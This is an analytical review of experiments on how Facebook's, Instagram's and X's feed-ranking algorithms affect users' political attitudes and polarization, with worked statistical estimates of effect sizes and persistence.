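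Bagchi and colleagues used a separate Meta dataset that records how often people viewed links to news sites. After the election, untrustworthy sites' share of these views dropped by about 24%, and it stayed lower until the following March. Guess and colleagues had reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower with the algorithm than with a chronological feed. Bagchi and colleagues think the emergency changes could account for a considerable part of that difference.

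A rough calculation shows how much. Suppose that untrustworthy content makes up 100 units of the chronological feed and 59 of the algorithmic one. If the emergency changes had reduced the second figure by 24% throughout the experiment, the normal algorithm would have shown

$$\frac{59}{1 - 0.24} \approx 78 \text{ units,}$$

which is 22% less than the chronological feed. The changes affected only a little over half of the experiment, though, and adjusting for that gives a gap of about 32%. On these numbers, the normal algorithm still reduced exposure to untrustworthy sources, but by less than the paper suggests.

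The calculation is only a guide, because its two datasets define "untrustworthy" differently. The emergency changes may also have reduced the share of untrustworthy content by more than 24%. If false stories surged after the election, as Bagchi and colleagues suggest they may have, that share would have risen without the changes. To explain the whole gap, the changes would have had to cut the share by about 41% throughout the experiment.

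Guess and colleagues had acknowledged in their paper that a different ranking system might have given different results. That is a reasonable caveat about applying the findings elsewhere, but they didn't tell readers that the algorithm changed halfway through the experiment. The omission matters less for the other two experiments, where treatment and control groups both had algorithmic feeds and the emergency changes presumably affected both. Even there, the researchers tested changes to an unusually clean feed.

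The effect on the polarization results is harder to judge. If Facebook's usual algorithm polarizes people by showing them inflammatory falsehoods, the chronological-feed experiment used a milder version of that algorithm as its comparison, which made it less likely to find an effect. But people with the chronological feed saw much more untrustworthy content than the control group and did not become measurably more polarized.

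#### Research that depends on the company

Only Meta could run these experiments, and only Meta knows exactly when it made most of the 63 changes. Bagchi and colleagues point out that platforms don't register changes to their algorithms in advance, as academics do with their research plans. A company that knew researchers were studying it could make its algorithm look better for a few months. Bagchi and colleagues don't show that Meta did this, and the emergency changes had another obvious purpose. The paper also cites claims by some Facebook employees that the company later reversed the changes for the sake of growth.

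Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison was the project's independent observer. According to Iyer, Wagner called the studies "rigorous, carefully checked, transparent, ethical, and path-breaking", but also said that Meta had set the agenda in ways that affected the researchers' overall independence. The academics could publish whatever they found, but Meta was closely involved in choosing what to study and how.

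Researchers can get around this by changing the feed from outside, as *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024) did in an experiment on X.

### Removing untrustworthy sources

*Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026) reports another experiment from the project, conducted during the same election. The researchers removed posts by repeat spreaders of misinformation, which reduced exposure to these sources in the feed by about 70% on both platforms. They again found no measurable effects on attitudes or beliefs, even among participants who had previously seen a lot of such content.

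University of Technology Sydney's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), by the misinformation researcher Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, reports that the experiment lasted three months and had nearly 16,000 participants, half of whom got the cleaned feed. The researchers measured ten outcomes on each platform, including polarization, trust in the media, belief in false claims and the ability to tell true claims from false ones.

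The result is less surprising given that the experiment removed only about three of the 250 posts a participant viewed each day. Untrustworthy sources supplied 1.1% of what the median Facebook user saw. If so few posts had a large effect on the average person's beliefs within three months, persuasion would be much easier than most research suggests.

Exposure was very uneven, though. About 53 million Facebook accounts, or 23% of users, received nearly 80% of the content from untrustworthy sources. For the most exposed 2.5% of users, nearly six million accounts, these sources supplied around 60% of the political and social content they saw from pages and groups. If the experiment's sample mirrored Facebook's users, it would have included at most about 400 such people. A simple comparison between two groups of 200 has a margin of error of about ±0.2 standard deviations, so the experiment could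 have missed a fairly large effect on the most exposed users.

Rizoiu also objects that "untrustworthy" here covers only sources that Meta's fact-checking partners had flagged at least twice. He cites an estimate that unflagged misleading content about COVID vaccines had 46 times the total impact of the content fact-checkers flagged. Removing flagged sources therefore gives little evidence about the effect of unflagged misleading content.

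Meta ended third-party fact-checking on Facebook in the US in April 2025, so nobody can repeat this experiment there today. Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues warn that exposure to falsehoods could increase considerably, so their figures apply to the platform as it was in 2020.

### Subscriptions to the other side's news

Ro'ee Levy changed people's feeds without access to Facebook's ranking system. In a field experiment reported in *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization* (2021), he randomly offered Facebook users subscriptions to liberal or conservative news outlets. Those who accepted began to see posts from these outlets, selected by Facebook's algorithm.

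The intervention changed about a tenth of the average participant's feed, and the effect lasted at least three months. It also changed what people read outside Facebook. Participants who got more conservative posts visited more conservative news sites, and the same was true of liberal posts and sites.

Levy found no evidence that the outlets' slant changed people's political opinions. But participants offered outlets from the other side became less hostile to the opposing party than those offered outlets from their own. Affective polarization fell by about one point on a 100-point scale, compared with a rise of about ten points in the US over the previous 20 years.

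Levy found an effect on affective polarization and the Meta experiments did not, but the results may differ more in statistical significance than in effect size. Levy's one-point effect is about 0.05 standard deviations if the standard deviation is 20 points, and less if it is larger. The Meta experiments can't clearly exclude an effect of that size.

There are also good reasons to expect a larger effect from Levy's experiment. He compared people offered news from the other side with people offered more from their own, a wider contrast than a comparison with an unchanged feed. His intervention consisted entirely of news, whereas Nyhan and colleagues demoted all kinds of posts and often replaced them with posts from neutral sources. His participants had also agreed to follow the new outlets, so they may have been more willing to read them.

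Levy's evidence on the algorithm is less favourable to Facebook than the 2020 results. Even when people had subscribed to outlets from the other side, Facebook was less likely to show them posts from those outlets than from outlets on their own side. He concludes that algorithms may limit exposure to opposing news and so increase polarization.

In the 2020 experiments, replacing the algorithm with a chronological feed did not change the ratio of own-side to other-side posts. This result and Levy's could both be right, because Levy looked at news outlets that people had only just started to follow, while the 2020 ratio covers everything in the feed, most of it from friends, pages and groups they already had. Facebook also changed its ranking between the two studies. Bakshy and colleagues, who looked only at serious news, found a small tilt in the same direction as Levy's.

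The tilt may partly reflect users' own behaviour. If a liberal follows Fox News but scrolls past its posts, a system that predicts engagement will show her fewer of them. The algorithm then reinforces a choice she has already made, but gives her fewer chances to change her mind.

Levy's figures suggest that the algorithm adds little to affective polarization by withholding the other side's posts. Affective polarization was only about one point lower among people offered the other side's outlets than among people offered their own side's, and the algorithm withheld only some of the other side's posts. If the effect is proportional to the number of posts people see, showing those posts as often as posts from their own side would have reduced affective polarization by a further fraction of a point.

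## X: switching the ranking algorithm on and off

Participants in the Meta experiments had used ranked feeds long before researchers changed them. If an algorithm shifts people's opinions soon after they start using it, and the shift lasts, taking the algorithm away from long-time users will show no effect. To find such a shift, researchers have to give the algorithm to people who aren't using it. This was possible on X in 2023 because users could choose between a ranked feed, "For you", and a chronological one, "Following".

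Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, ran this experiment on 4,965 active American users, without X's cooperation.

### Two experiments in one

In July 2023 the polling company YouGov asked the participants which feed they used, and 76% were on the ranked feed, which was the default. The researchers then randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks, and paid them $2.50 for staying on it and answering a second survey. About 85% said afterwards that they had used the assigned feed always or most of the time.

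Gauthier and colleagues analysed people separately by the feed they had started on. About half of the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed had to switch the algorithm on, and about half of the 3,759 who started on the ranked feed had to switch it off. The table shows the results for the four groups.

| | Started chronological, stayed | Started chronological, switched on | Started ranked, stayed | Started ranked, switched off |
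|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |
| Republican share of policy priorities | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Call the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Lack a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |

Switching the algorithm on raised the share of priorities that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime, by 4.7 percentage points. It also raised opposition to the Trump investigations by 5.5 points and the share of users without a positive view of Zelensky by 7.4 points. These estimates are rough. The 95% interval for the Zelensky estimate, for instance, runs from 1.8 to 13.0 points.

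The researchers also combined all the questions about policy and current news into one index. It moved 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction, with a 95% interval of 0.04 to 0.21. Engagement with X rose by 0.14 standard deviations.

Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. The index moved by 0.02 standard deviations, if anything in the conservative direction. Switching it on or off did not affect a combined measure of partisanship and affective polarization. Both estimates were within 0.005 standard deviations of zero.

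### Why switching off changed nothing

A significant effect in one group and an insignificant one in another don't prove that the effects differ, because the second could just be a slightly smaller or noisier version of the first. Gauthier and colleagues report formal tests of symmetry in their supplement, but readers can do a rough one with the published estimates. If the algorithm's effect were fully reversible, switching it off should have moved the index as far to the left as switching it on moved it to the right, and the two estimates would add up to about zero. They add up to

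$$0.124 + 0.017 = 0.141, \qquad \text{standard error} \approx \sqrt{0.043^2 + 0.023^2} \approx 0.049$$

The standard errors come from the published P values. The 95% margin is about ±0.10, so the asymmetry in political attitudes is probably not due to chance. For engagement, the same calculation gives 0.09 ± 0.13, so people may well use X more with the algorithm and less without it by a similar amount.

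The asymmetry is harder to explain. Gauthier and colleagues favour the explanation that the algorithm's influence persists after people turn it off. The table fits this rather well, since after seven weeks the people who had switched the algorithm on gave much the same answers as its long-time users. But this would mean that years on the ranked feed had changed people's answers no more than seven weeks did, which is a little surprising. The match could also be a coincidence, because different kinds of people had chosen the two feeds.

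Users who started on the chronological feed were slightly older, more often white and more often college-educated. They also used X more, and 73% of them used it for hard news, compared with 68% of the others. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted each group to resemble the other on characteristics like these, and the results held up.

The researchers acknowledge that reweighting can't correct for traits they didn't measure. Users have to choose to leave the default feed, and someone who does so to follow the news closely may react more strongly to political posts than someone who has never looked at the settings. The 0.12 is therefore an estimate for the quarter of users who had opted out of the algorithm, and it could be too high or too low for everyone else.

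The paper's phrase "initial exposure" may also be slightly misleading, because the ranked feed was the default and many of these people had presumably used it before leaving it. No group in this experiment had the algorithm switched on and then off again, which would have tested persistence more directly by showing whether people's opinions drifted back.

### News outlets out, activists in

To see what the algorithm changed, Gauthier and colleagues asked participants to install a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds, and several hundred did. A language model then labelled the posts.

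| Share of posts | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| From news outlets | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |

The ranked feed showed two or three more conservative posts per hundred than the chronological one, but liberal posts still outnumbered conservative ones by almost two to one, in a sample with more than twice as many Democrats as Republicans. That increase seems small to have caused the shift in opinion. The ranked feed also showed less than half as many posts from news outlets, which may have mattered as much. Participants got all of these changes at once, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

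The proposed reason the effect persists is that people follow accounts the algorithm shows them. Participants who switched it on became 3.7 percentage points more likely to follow conservative accounts, with the clearest increase for conservative activists. People who switched it off didn't unfollow the accounts they already followed, so their chronological feeds still included posts from accounts the algorithm may have shown them.

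Gauthier and colleagues checked this by looking at the chronological feeds people would have returned to. For people who had spent seven weeks with the algorithm on, these feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had stayed chronological. That difference looks large next to a 3.7-point rise in following. Only 599 participants ran the extension at the end, and if about a quarter had started on the chronological feed, as in the full sample, the comparison involves around 150 people. The direction of the difference supports the explanation, but its size is uncertain.

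If the algorithm works this way, a chronological feed, the usual basis for comparison, doesn't show what people would see without algorithms, because an algorithm helped them decide whom to follow. The same could be true on Facebook, where replacing the ranked feed changed no measured attitudes, but nobody has run an experiment there that switches the algorithm on.

The algorithm already favoured right-wing content before Elon Musk bought the platform. *Algorithmic amplification of politics on Twitter* (2022), by Ferenc Huszár and colleagues, found this tilt in the ranking that Twitter introduced in 2016, according to Gauthier and colleagues' summary. *Liberals and conservatives share information differently on social media* adds that, in that study, the algorithm amplified Republican members of Congress more than Democratic ones.

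Not every audit of Twitter found such a general tilt. In *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (2023), Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi compared how much the algorithm promoted the different accounts each participant followed. For 51 far-left participants, it amplified tweets from far-left accounts by about 22%, while its effect on tweets from right-leaning accounts could not be distinguished from zero. An algorithm can favour each user's own side among the accounts they follow and still favour the right overall if right-wing accounts gain more than left-wing ones.

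X's conservative tilt, like TikTok's tilt towards Republican videos, may simply result from ranking by engagement. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi favours this explanation and adds that the tilt could be to the left in another country. Posts in the ranked feed had almost five times as many likes on average as those in the chronological feed, which fits this explanation but doesn't rule out a deliberate preference as well.

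### A shift in one direction

The main result is that average opinion moved to the right, which is neither homogenization nor polarization. If the algorithm had been putting people in filter bubbles and driving the two sides apart, Democrats should have moved to the left.

Conservative posts made up 9.3% of the political content in Democrats' ranked feeds, compared with 5.4% in their chronological ones, so the algorithm doesn't seem to have narrowed what they saw either. It did favour activists on the user's own side, though, both for Democrats and for everyone else. Democrats' opinions barely changed. Republicans and independents seem to account for the whole shift, although Gauthier and colleagues warn that the sample is too small for a reliable comparison.

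If that pattern is real, Democrats and Republicans ended up slightly further apart on policy because one side moved and the other didn't. That would be a mild form of ideological polarization, though the survey found no change in affective polarization.

The experiment also did not measure whether users' feeds became more alike. They may have, because the median post had 40 likes in the chronological feed and 933 in the ranked one, and posts that popular are more likely to appear in many people's feeds. But two people can both see more popular posts without seeing the same ones.

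### Moving hostile posts up and down

Gauthier and colleagues changed everything that separates a ranked feed from a chronological one, but Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, changed only one kind of post. The figures below are from the 2024 preprint of the study, which *Science* published in 2025.

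They recruited 1,256 Democrats and Republicans in the summer of 2024, during the presidential campaign. A browser extension intercepted each person's "For you" feed and sent it to a server, where a language model checked every political post for eight features. These included hostility towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices or partisan violence, opposition to bipartisanship, and a biased reading of politically charged facts. A post with at least four of the eight counted as hostile. Before the intervention, about a tenth of the posts participants viewed met this standard.

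After three days of normal use, the extension reranked the treatment groups' feeds for a week. In one experiment, it moved hostile posts far down the feed, which cut exposure to them by 91%. In the other, it added hostile posts that matched the user's politics, taken from other participants' feeds, which raised exposure by 23%. The control groups kept their usual feeds.

| Change in warmth towards the other party (0–100) | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
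|---|---|---|
| Asked within the feed | +3.2 (1.2 to 5.3) | −2.6 (−4.5 to −0.6) |
| Asked after the experiment | +2.1 (0.2 to 4.1) | −2.5 (−4.8 to −0.2) |

The brackets give 95% intervals. The intervals for the later survey barely exclude zero, but all four estimates are in the expected direction, and the effect didn't differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans. The later effects are about 0.1 s.d. (again assuming a standard deviation of 20 points), larger than the Meta experiments found after three months.

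The reduction and the increase had about the same effect, although they changed the feed by very different amounts. Participants viewed an average of 158 posts a day. If about 17 of those were hostile, the reduction removed around 15 a day, while the increase added only about four. Adding a hostile post would then have roughly four times the effect of removing one. This difference may be real, because the inserted posts suited the user's politics and could come from feeds more extreme than their own. But the intervals are wide enough that much of the difference could be chance.

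Piccardi and colleagues equate the later effects with three or more years of growth in American affective polarization. They surveyed people the day after the experiment, so the comparison shows how large the effects were but not how long they lasted. Effects on anger and sadness were about 4 to 5 points on a 100-point scale when participants answered the extension's questions within the feed, but had disappeared by the final survey. However, a platform that adopted this ranking would apply it every day, so the effects wouldn't have to outlast the treatment to matter.

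Participants probably weren't just telling the researchers what they wanted to hear. About 74% said they had noticed no effect of the extension on their experience, and the others guessed at changes the researchers hadn't made. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that they had avoided removing posts because of possible concerns about censorship. Someone who scrolled far enough would still find the demoted posts.

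These results are compatible with the lack of an effect on affective polarization in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment. Chronological feeds also contain hostile posts, so switching between the two feeds changes the amount of hostility much less than filtering that demotes nearly all of it. The reranking experiment shows that the choice of posts can affect how people feel about the other party, but whether X's own ranking does so depends on how much hostility it adds.

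#### The cost to the platform

Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effect on time spent, likes or reposts, and suggest that a platform could demote hostile posts without losing much engagement. Their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence on attitudes. Participants shown more hostile posts reposted 1.07% of what they saw, compared with 0.52% in their control group. Those shown fewer reposted 0.46%, compared with 0.74% in theirs. Neither difference was significant, but effects half as large would still matter to a platform. The researchers also asked participants to use X every day and paid them $20 for finishing, so the experiment can't show whether people would visit less often if their feeds had fewer hostile posts.

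They found that political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. If that holds generally, a ranking that rewards engagement would promote hostility mostly as a side effect of promoting political posts.

### What people engage with and what they say they want

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Smitha Milli, Micah Carroll and colleagues measured how much hostility Twitter's ranking added. In February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets in each of 806 users' ranked feeds and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. Users then rated all the tweets in random order, without knowing which feed each came from.

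Tweets in the ranked feed were more partisan than those in the chronological feed and expressed more hostility towards the reader's opponents or allies, each by 0.24 s.d. Political tweets in the ranked feed also expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed, by 0.75 s.d. Readers said that the ranked tweets made them feel worse about the other side (by 0.17 s.d.) and slightly better about their own (0.08 s.d.).

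Users reported these reactions to single tweets seconds after reading them, and the reactions may fade before the user closes the app. They are consistent with surveys that found no lasting effect, but they suggest that Twitter's ranking pushed in the direction that Piccardi and colleagues later showed could matter.

Milli and colleagues also asked users, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see others like it. Users preferred the algorithm's choices by only 0.06 s.d. overall, and they liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed, by 0.18 s.d. Predicted engagement was therefore a poor guide to which political tweets people wanted, even though Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranked feed kept users on the platform longer.

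To test whether ranking by what people say they want would help, Milli and colleagues simulated a feed of the ten tweets that each user had rated highest out of the twenty or so collected. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, almost entirely because it dropped tweets from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's feed.

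By this measure, engagement ranking made feeds more hostile but less one-sided than users would have chosen for themselves. Ranking by users' stated preferences could therefore create a stronger filter bubble than ranking by engagement, but it doesn't have to. When Milli and colleagues broke ties between equally rated tweets in favour of those without hostility, the feed had far fewer hostile tweets and did not lean further towards the user's own side. They point out that half of their small pool of tweets came from the engagement ranking, so it may have contained few polite tweets from opponents for people to choose.

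### Replies and values

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, an audit published in August 2026, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues compared the ranking with users' basic values. In September and October 2024, they asked 715 American users how important 19 values were to them, such as caring, tradition, achievement and security. They used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts from accounts the users followed, and estimated which values made a post more likely to reach the "For you" feed.

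They then compared two rankings, the user's order of values and the algorithm's, using a rank correlation. It is 1 if the orders are the same and −1 if one is the reverse of the other:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here $d_i$ is the difference between a value's positions in the two orders, and $n$ is the number of values. Suppose a user ranks four values in the order caring, security, tradition, achievement, while the algorithm promotes tradition most, then security, achievement and caring. The differences are 3, 0, 2 and 1, and their squares add up to 14, so the correlation is −0.4.

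| | Average correlation with users' own values |
|---|---|
| Posts from followed accounts | 0.30 |
| What the algorithm amplified, all users | −0.15 |
| What it amplified, Democrats | −0.23 |
| What it amplified, Republicans | −0.04 |

People followed accounts that broadly shared their values, but the algorithm favoured posts expressing values they cared about less. A second study by the same researchers again found a negative correlation for Democrats (−0.20) but a slightly positive one for Republicans (0.04).

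Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are responsible. Among supporters of both parties, likes and reposts matched users' values fairly well, but replies matched them much less, and Democrats' replies had a slightly negative correlation with their values (−0.07). People often reply to argue, and the ranking gives predicted replies far more weight than predicted likes. If a Democrat argues with a post, X could therefore show her more posts like it, and arguing with those could bring still more.

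Simulations assume this kind of feedback loop, but the study doesn't show it operating. The data on individual engagement cover 961 actions by 149 people. If 6.8% of those actions were replies, the share Epstein and colleagues give, there were about 65 replies. The researchers say the explanation still needs a causal test.

The gap between the parties might also have a simpler cause. The amplification scores seem to come from one analysis of everybody's posts, so they show what the algorithm promotes in general. It favoured posts about tradition, security and following rules, and demoted posts about caring and concern for others. If Republicans value tradition and security more than Democrats do, the same ranking will fit Republicans' values better even if X treats everyone alike.

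Epstein and colleagues measured values, not anger. A post about obeying rules can express a value that a user ranks low without annoying her. But news coverage went further than the paper. 404 Media (2026) and Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* both reported that X serves more "ragebait" to Democrats.

X hadn't formally responded when Engadget wrote about the study. Nikita Bier, whom Engadget describes as the company's former head of product, replied on 18 August 2026 that the finding "is no longer true". He wrote that the reply predictor had been the largest cause of ragebait, and that the company had been "aware" that angry replies led people to see more of it. He said that in July the company had multiplied the predictor's weight by 15 for posts by friends, and that this had greatly reduced the problem.

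Bier's account supports the explanation that Epstein and colleagues could only propose, though Bier is defending the product. It is less clear that the change would alter their result. Extra weight for friends' posts mainly helps them compete with strangers' posts for space in the feed, but Epstein and colleagues studied only posts from accounts people already followed. If "friends" means those accounts, a fifteenfold boost would make predicted replies count for more in that part of the feed and might even increase the mismatch there.

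## From short experiments on individuals to long-run effects on populations

The experiments on Facebook, Instagram and X changed individuals' feeds for a week to three months, but the fears about recommenders concern whole countries over many years. To judge those fears from the experiments, we have to make assumptions about effects too small to detect, whether small effects add up or fade, what happens when everybody's feed changes at once, and how the people who write the posts respond.

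### Effects too small to detect

Any experiment's estimate varies by luck, and its standard error measures how much. For a simple comparison of two groups with $n_1$ and $n_2$ people, the standard error in standard deviations of the outcome is

$$SE \approx \sqrt{\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}}$$

Researchers usually call an estimate significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. A true effect of exactly that size would pass the test only half the time, because the estimate is as likely to fall below the true effect as above it. For the usual target of an 80% chance of passing, the true effect has to be 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 standard errors in total.

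Gauthier and colleagues found that switching on X's algorithmic feed shifted political attitudes, but switching it off did not. Most participants had started on the algorithmic feed, so the two comparisons had very different group sizes.

| | Group sizes | Standard error | Smallest effect usually detectable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching the algorithm on | 626 and 580 | 0.058 | 0.16 s.d. |
| Switching the algorithm off | 1,841 and 1,918 | 0.033 | 0.09 s.d. |

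The experiment was better at detecting an effect of switching the algorithm off than of switching it on, so a smaller sample can't explain why it found no effect of switching off. Adjusting for participants' characteristics before the experiment lowers the smallest effect it could reliably detect in both cases. With the standard errors implied by the published estimates for the attitude index (about 0.043 for switching on and 0.023 for switching off), these minimums fall to about 0.12 and 0.06.

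The estimated effect of switching on was also 0.12, right at the limit. An estimate had to be above about 0.08 to count as significant, so if the true effect was 0.05, the result would have been either not significant or an overestimate. The estimate of 0.12 may still be about right, but a repeat of the experiment would probably find a smaller effect.

Slow effects are much harder to detect. According to figures Cunningham cites, American affective polarization has grown by about 0.03 standard deviations a year. If a feed caused all of this growth at a steady rate, it would add only 0.004 standard deviations in seven weeks, and a simple comparison would need nearly a million people in each group to detect it. Even if adjusting for earlier answers removed four-fifths of the variation between people, each group would need about 190,000. The Facebook experiment that demoted like-minded sources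 had 23,377 participants in total.

### Whether effects add up or fade

Suppose that a feed moves a user's opinion by $p$ every week, and that a share $d$ of the accumulated shift $x$ fades every week:

$$x_{t+1} = (1-d)\,x_t + p$$

If nothing fades, the shift grows without limit. Otherwise it levels off at $p/d$, where the weekly loss equals the weekly push. With a push of 0.01 s.d. a week, the shift develops like this:

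| Share that fades each week | After 7 weeks | After 1 year | After 5 years | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.52 | 2.60 | None |
| 1% | 0.07 | 0.41 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The top and bottom rows differ by only 0.02 s.d. after seven weeks, which the X experiment couldn't have detected, but after five years the shift in the top row is 26 times the shift in the bottom row. Multiplying a short-term effect by the number of weeks in a year assumes that the effect keeps accumulating at the same rate, as in the top row. That can't hold for long with a push of this size, because it would move an average person past more than 99% of the population within five years.

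To choose between the rows, researchers need to follow up with people after a treatment has ended. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), researchers randomly assigned 1,104 Democrats to chat for five minutes with a bot about either cats and dogs or how Republicans think about environmental policy. A week later, 924 of them answered a second survey. Those who had chatted about Republicans still felt warmer towards them than the others did, but only by about 0.15 s.d. According to the paper, the effects of single conversations across party lines had faded after three months in earlier studies, and brief online treatments had lost much of their effect within two weeks.

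If half of a shift fades each week, the total can never exceed twice the shift produced in one week. But a five-minute chat is a poor proxy for a feed that somebody reads every day. Repetition might make a shift last longer, and shifts in policy opinions may fade at a different rate from shifts in feelings about the other party. Few of the feed experiments give a better measure of how quickly shifts fade. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), Piccardi and colleagues' experiment on hostile posts, the final survey came only a day after the feeds returned to normal.

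Habits can outlast a treatment. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020) studied people who deactivated Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections, and found a large and persistent fall in their use of it afterwards. The accounts that people follow can also outlast a treatment, and Gauthier and colleagues use this to explain why switching X's algorithm off changed nothing. In the formula, each new follow preserves some of the push even if the user turns the algorithm off.

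That is a good reason to expect some persistence, but the researchers didn't directly test how long opinions last. The full headline of The News Minute's *A few weeks of X's algorithm can make you more right-wing* nevertheless includes the claim that the effect "doesn't wear off quickly".

*Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA*, a summary from the University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers is based, suggests that party loyalties may take much longer to shift than the few weeks of the experiment. That may be true, but the estimates for partisanship were almost exactly zero, so there is no short-term change to extrapolate.

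### When everybody's feed changes

An experiment that changes one woman's feed leaves her friends' feeds, her newspaper and her party unchanged. Let $a$ be the effect of her own feed on her opinions and $b$ the effect on her of everyone else's feeds. The experiment measures $a$, but changing everyone's feed would have an effect of $a+b$. If $a$ is 0.02 standard deviations and $b$ is 0.04, the experiment measures only a third of the total effect. $b$ can be negative, for instance if people react against friends who have become more partisan.

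#### Leaving Facebook and Instagram

Closing an account is a much bigger change than a new ranking because it removes everything a person sees on the platform. In the 2018 experiment, leaving Facebook reduced political polarization. People who left also knew less about the news and spent more time watching television alone and more time with family and friends.

Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) ran a far larger version as part of the project with Meta, reported in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*. They recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who were willing to leave the platform temporarily. They paid 27% of them $150 to stay away for the six weeks before the election and the rest $25 for one week, so the two groups' time away differed by about five weeks.

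The researchers also adjusted for people who logged in anyway. If assignment to the longer break changed an attitude by 0.04 standard deviations and reduced days of use by 80%, the estimated effect of staying off completely would be 0.04 ÷ 0.8, or 0.05 standard deviations.

Leaving either platform had precisely estimated effects close to zero on affective polarization and on disagreement over policy. Leaving Facebook may have reduced reported support for Donald Trump, but this result did not meet the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance. Leaving either platform reduced political participation, mostly online.

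The contrast with 2018 has at least two possible explanations. The 2020 Facebook sample was more than ten times larger than in any earlier deactivation experiment, so the 2018 estimate is much less precise. The elections also differed, and in the last weeks of a presidential campaign, people who leave Facebook still hear about politics almost everywhere else.

Both experiments mostly measure $a$, because the participants' friends stayed on Facebook and journalists kept reporting what spread there. The 2024 paper warns that deactivating many users at once could change how people get information and what the media cover. The sample was also unusual, since fewer than 0.2% of the 10.6 million Facebook users invited ended up in it, although the researchers weighted it to resemble the platform's users more closely. In *Facebook went away. Political divides didn't budge*, an article from the Stanford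 Institute for Economic Policy Research, Matthew Gentzkow says the platforms may have contributed to polarization in the past even if using them just before the election had little effect.

#### Twitter under a new owner

Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in October 2022 changed the platform for everybody at once. He reinstated banned accounts, and in 2023 the company changed its ranking to show more posts from accounts that users didn't follow. Serlin and Yorgason (2026), in *Buying Followers*, used 145 questions from a Pew Research Center panel to measure how the opinions of Twitter's existing users changed. The answers came from 8,362 people between January 2020 and September 2024.

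They compared people who had used Twitter daily in May 2021 with everyone else, a method called difference-in-differences:

$$\text{effect} = (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{daily users}} - (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{others}}$$

If daily users moved 0.10 standard deviations to the right and others moved 0.06, the estimated effect would be 0.04. Sorting people by their use in 2021 keeps those who joined because they liked Musk's changes from distorting the result.

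The estimated shift towards conservative positions ranged from 0.036 to 0.057 standard deviations and persisted for up to two years. The smallest estimate equals 34% of the earlier gap in opinion between men and women. King's College London's *Study examines impact of billionaire's social media acquisition on political views* describes the shift as modest but comparable to the influence of media such as Fox News. A separate election survey of 2,171 people gave somewhat larger estimates, from 0.05 to 0.15.

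Opinions moved most on race, economic fairness and the war in Ukraine, and hardly at all on climate, where Musk is less conservative. Users didn't move towards the Republican Party on average, because Republicans became fonder of it while Democrats moved slightly away from it. This divergence between the parties' supporters is closer to polarization than anything in the X experiment.

The method works only if, without Musk's purchase, daily Twitter users would have changed in parallel with other people. Serlin and Yorgason sensibly checked that Twitter users hadn't already been moving right, and that people who didn't use Twitter daily but resembled them in traits such as age and education didn't move right afterwards. But the surveys from before the purchase include the summer of the 2020 Black Lives Matter protests. If Twitter users had moved unusually far left on race that year and then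 drifted back, the result would look much like an effect of the purchase. The simplest version of the analysis shows some sign of a leftward trend before the purchase, though the trend isn't clear in the version that compares people with similar characteristics.

Non-users aren't a perfect comparison group either. If Twitter changed what politicians said and television covered, non-users' opinions may have shifted too, and the method subtracts that shift. The resulting estimate includes Twitter users' influence on one another but can miss Twitter's influence on the rest of the country. The method also can't separate the effect of the new ranking from the effects of the reinstated accounts, the departures or Musk's fame.

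Even so, the study is useful evidence about whether effects accumulate. In the X experiment, attitudes moved by 0.12 s.d. in seven weeks. At that rate, and with no fading, they would move about 1.8 s.d. in two years, more than 30 times the change Serlin and Yorgason found. The two studies cover different people and different changes, so their results needn't match closely. But a gap this large makes it very hard to believe that effects accumulate without limit.

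A platform-wide effect may stay small partly because people leave. Liberals were more likely to leave, and people who had stopped using Twitter daily by 2024 showed no shift relative to non-users. This comparison isn't experimental, since people chose whether to leave, but it is consistent with the effect lasting only if users keep seeing the posts.

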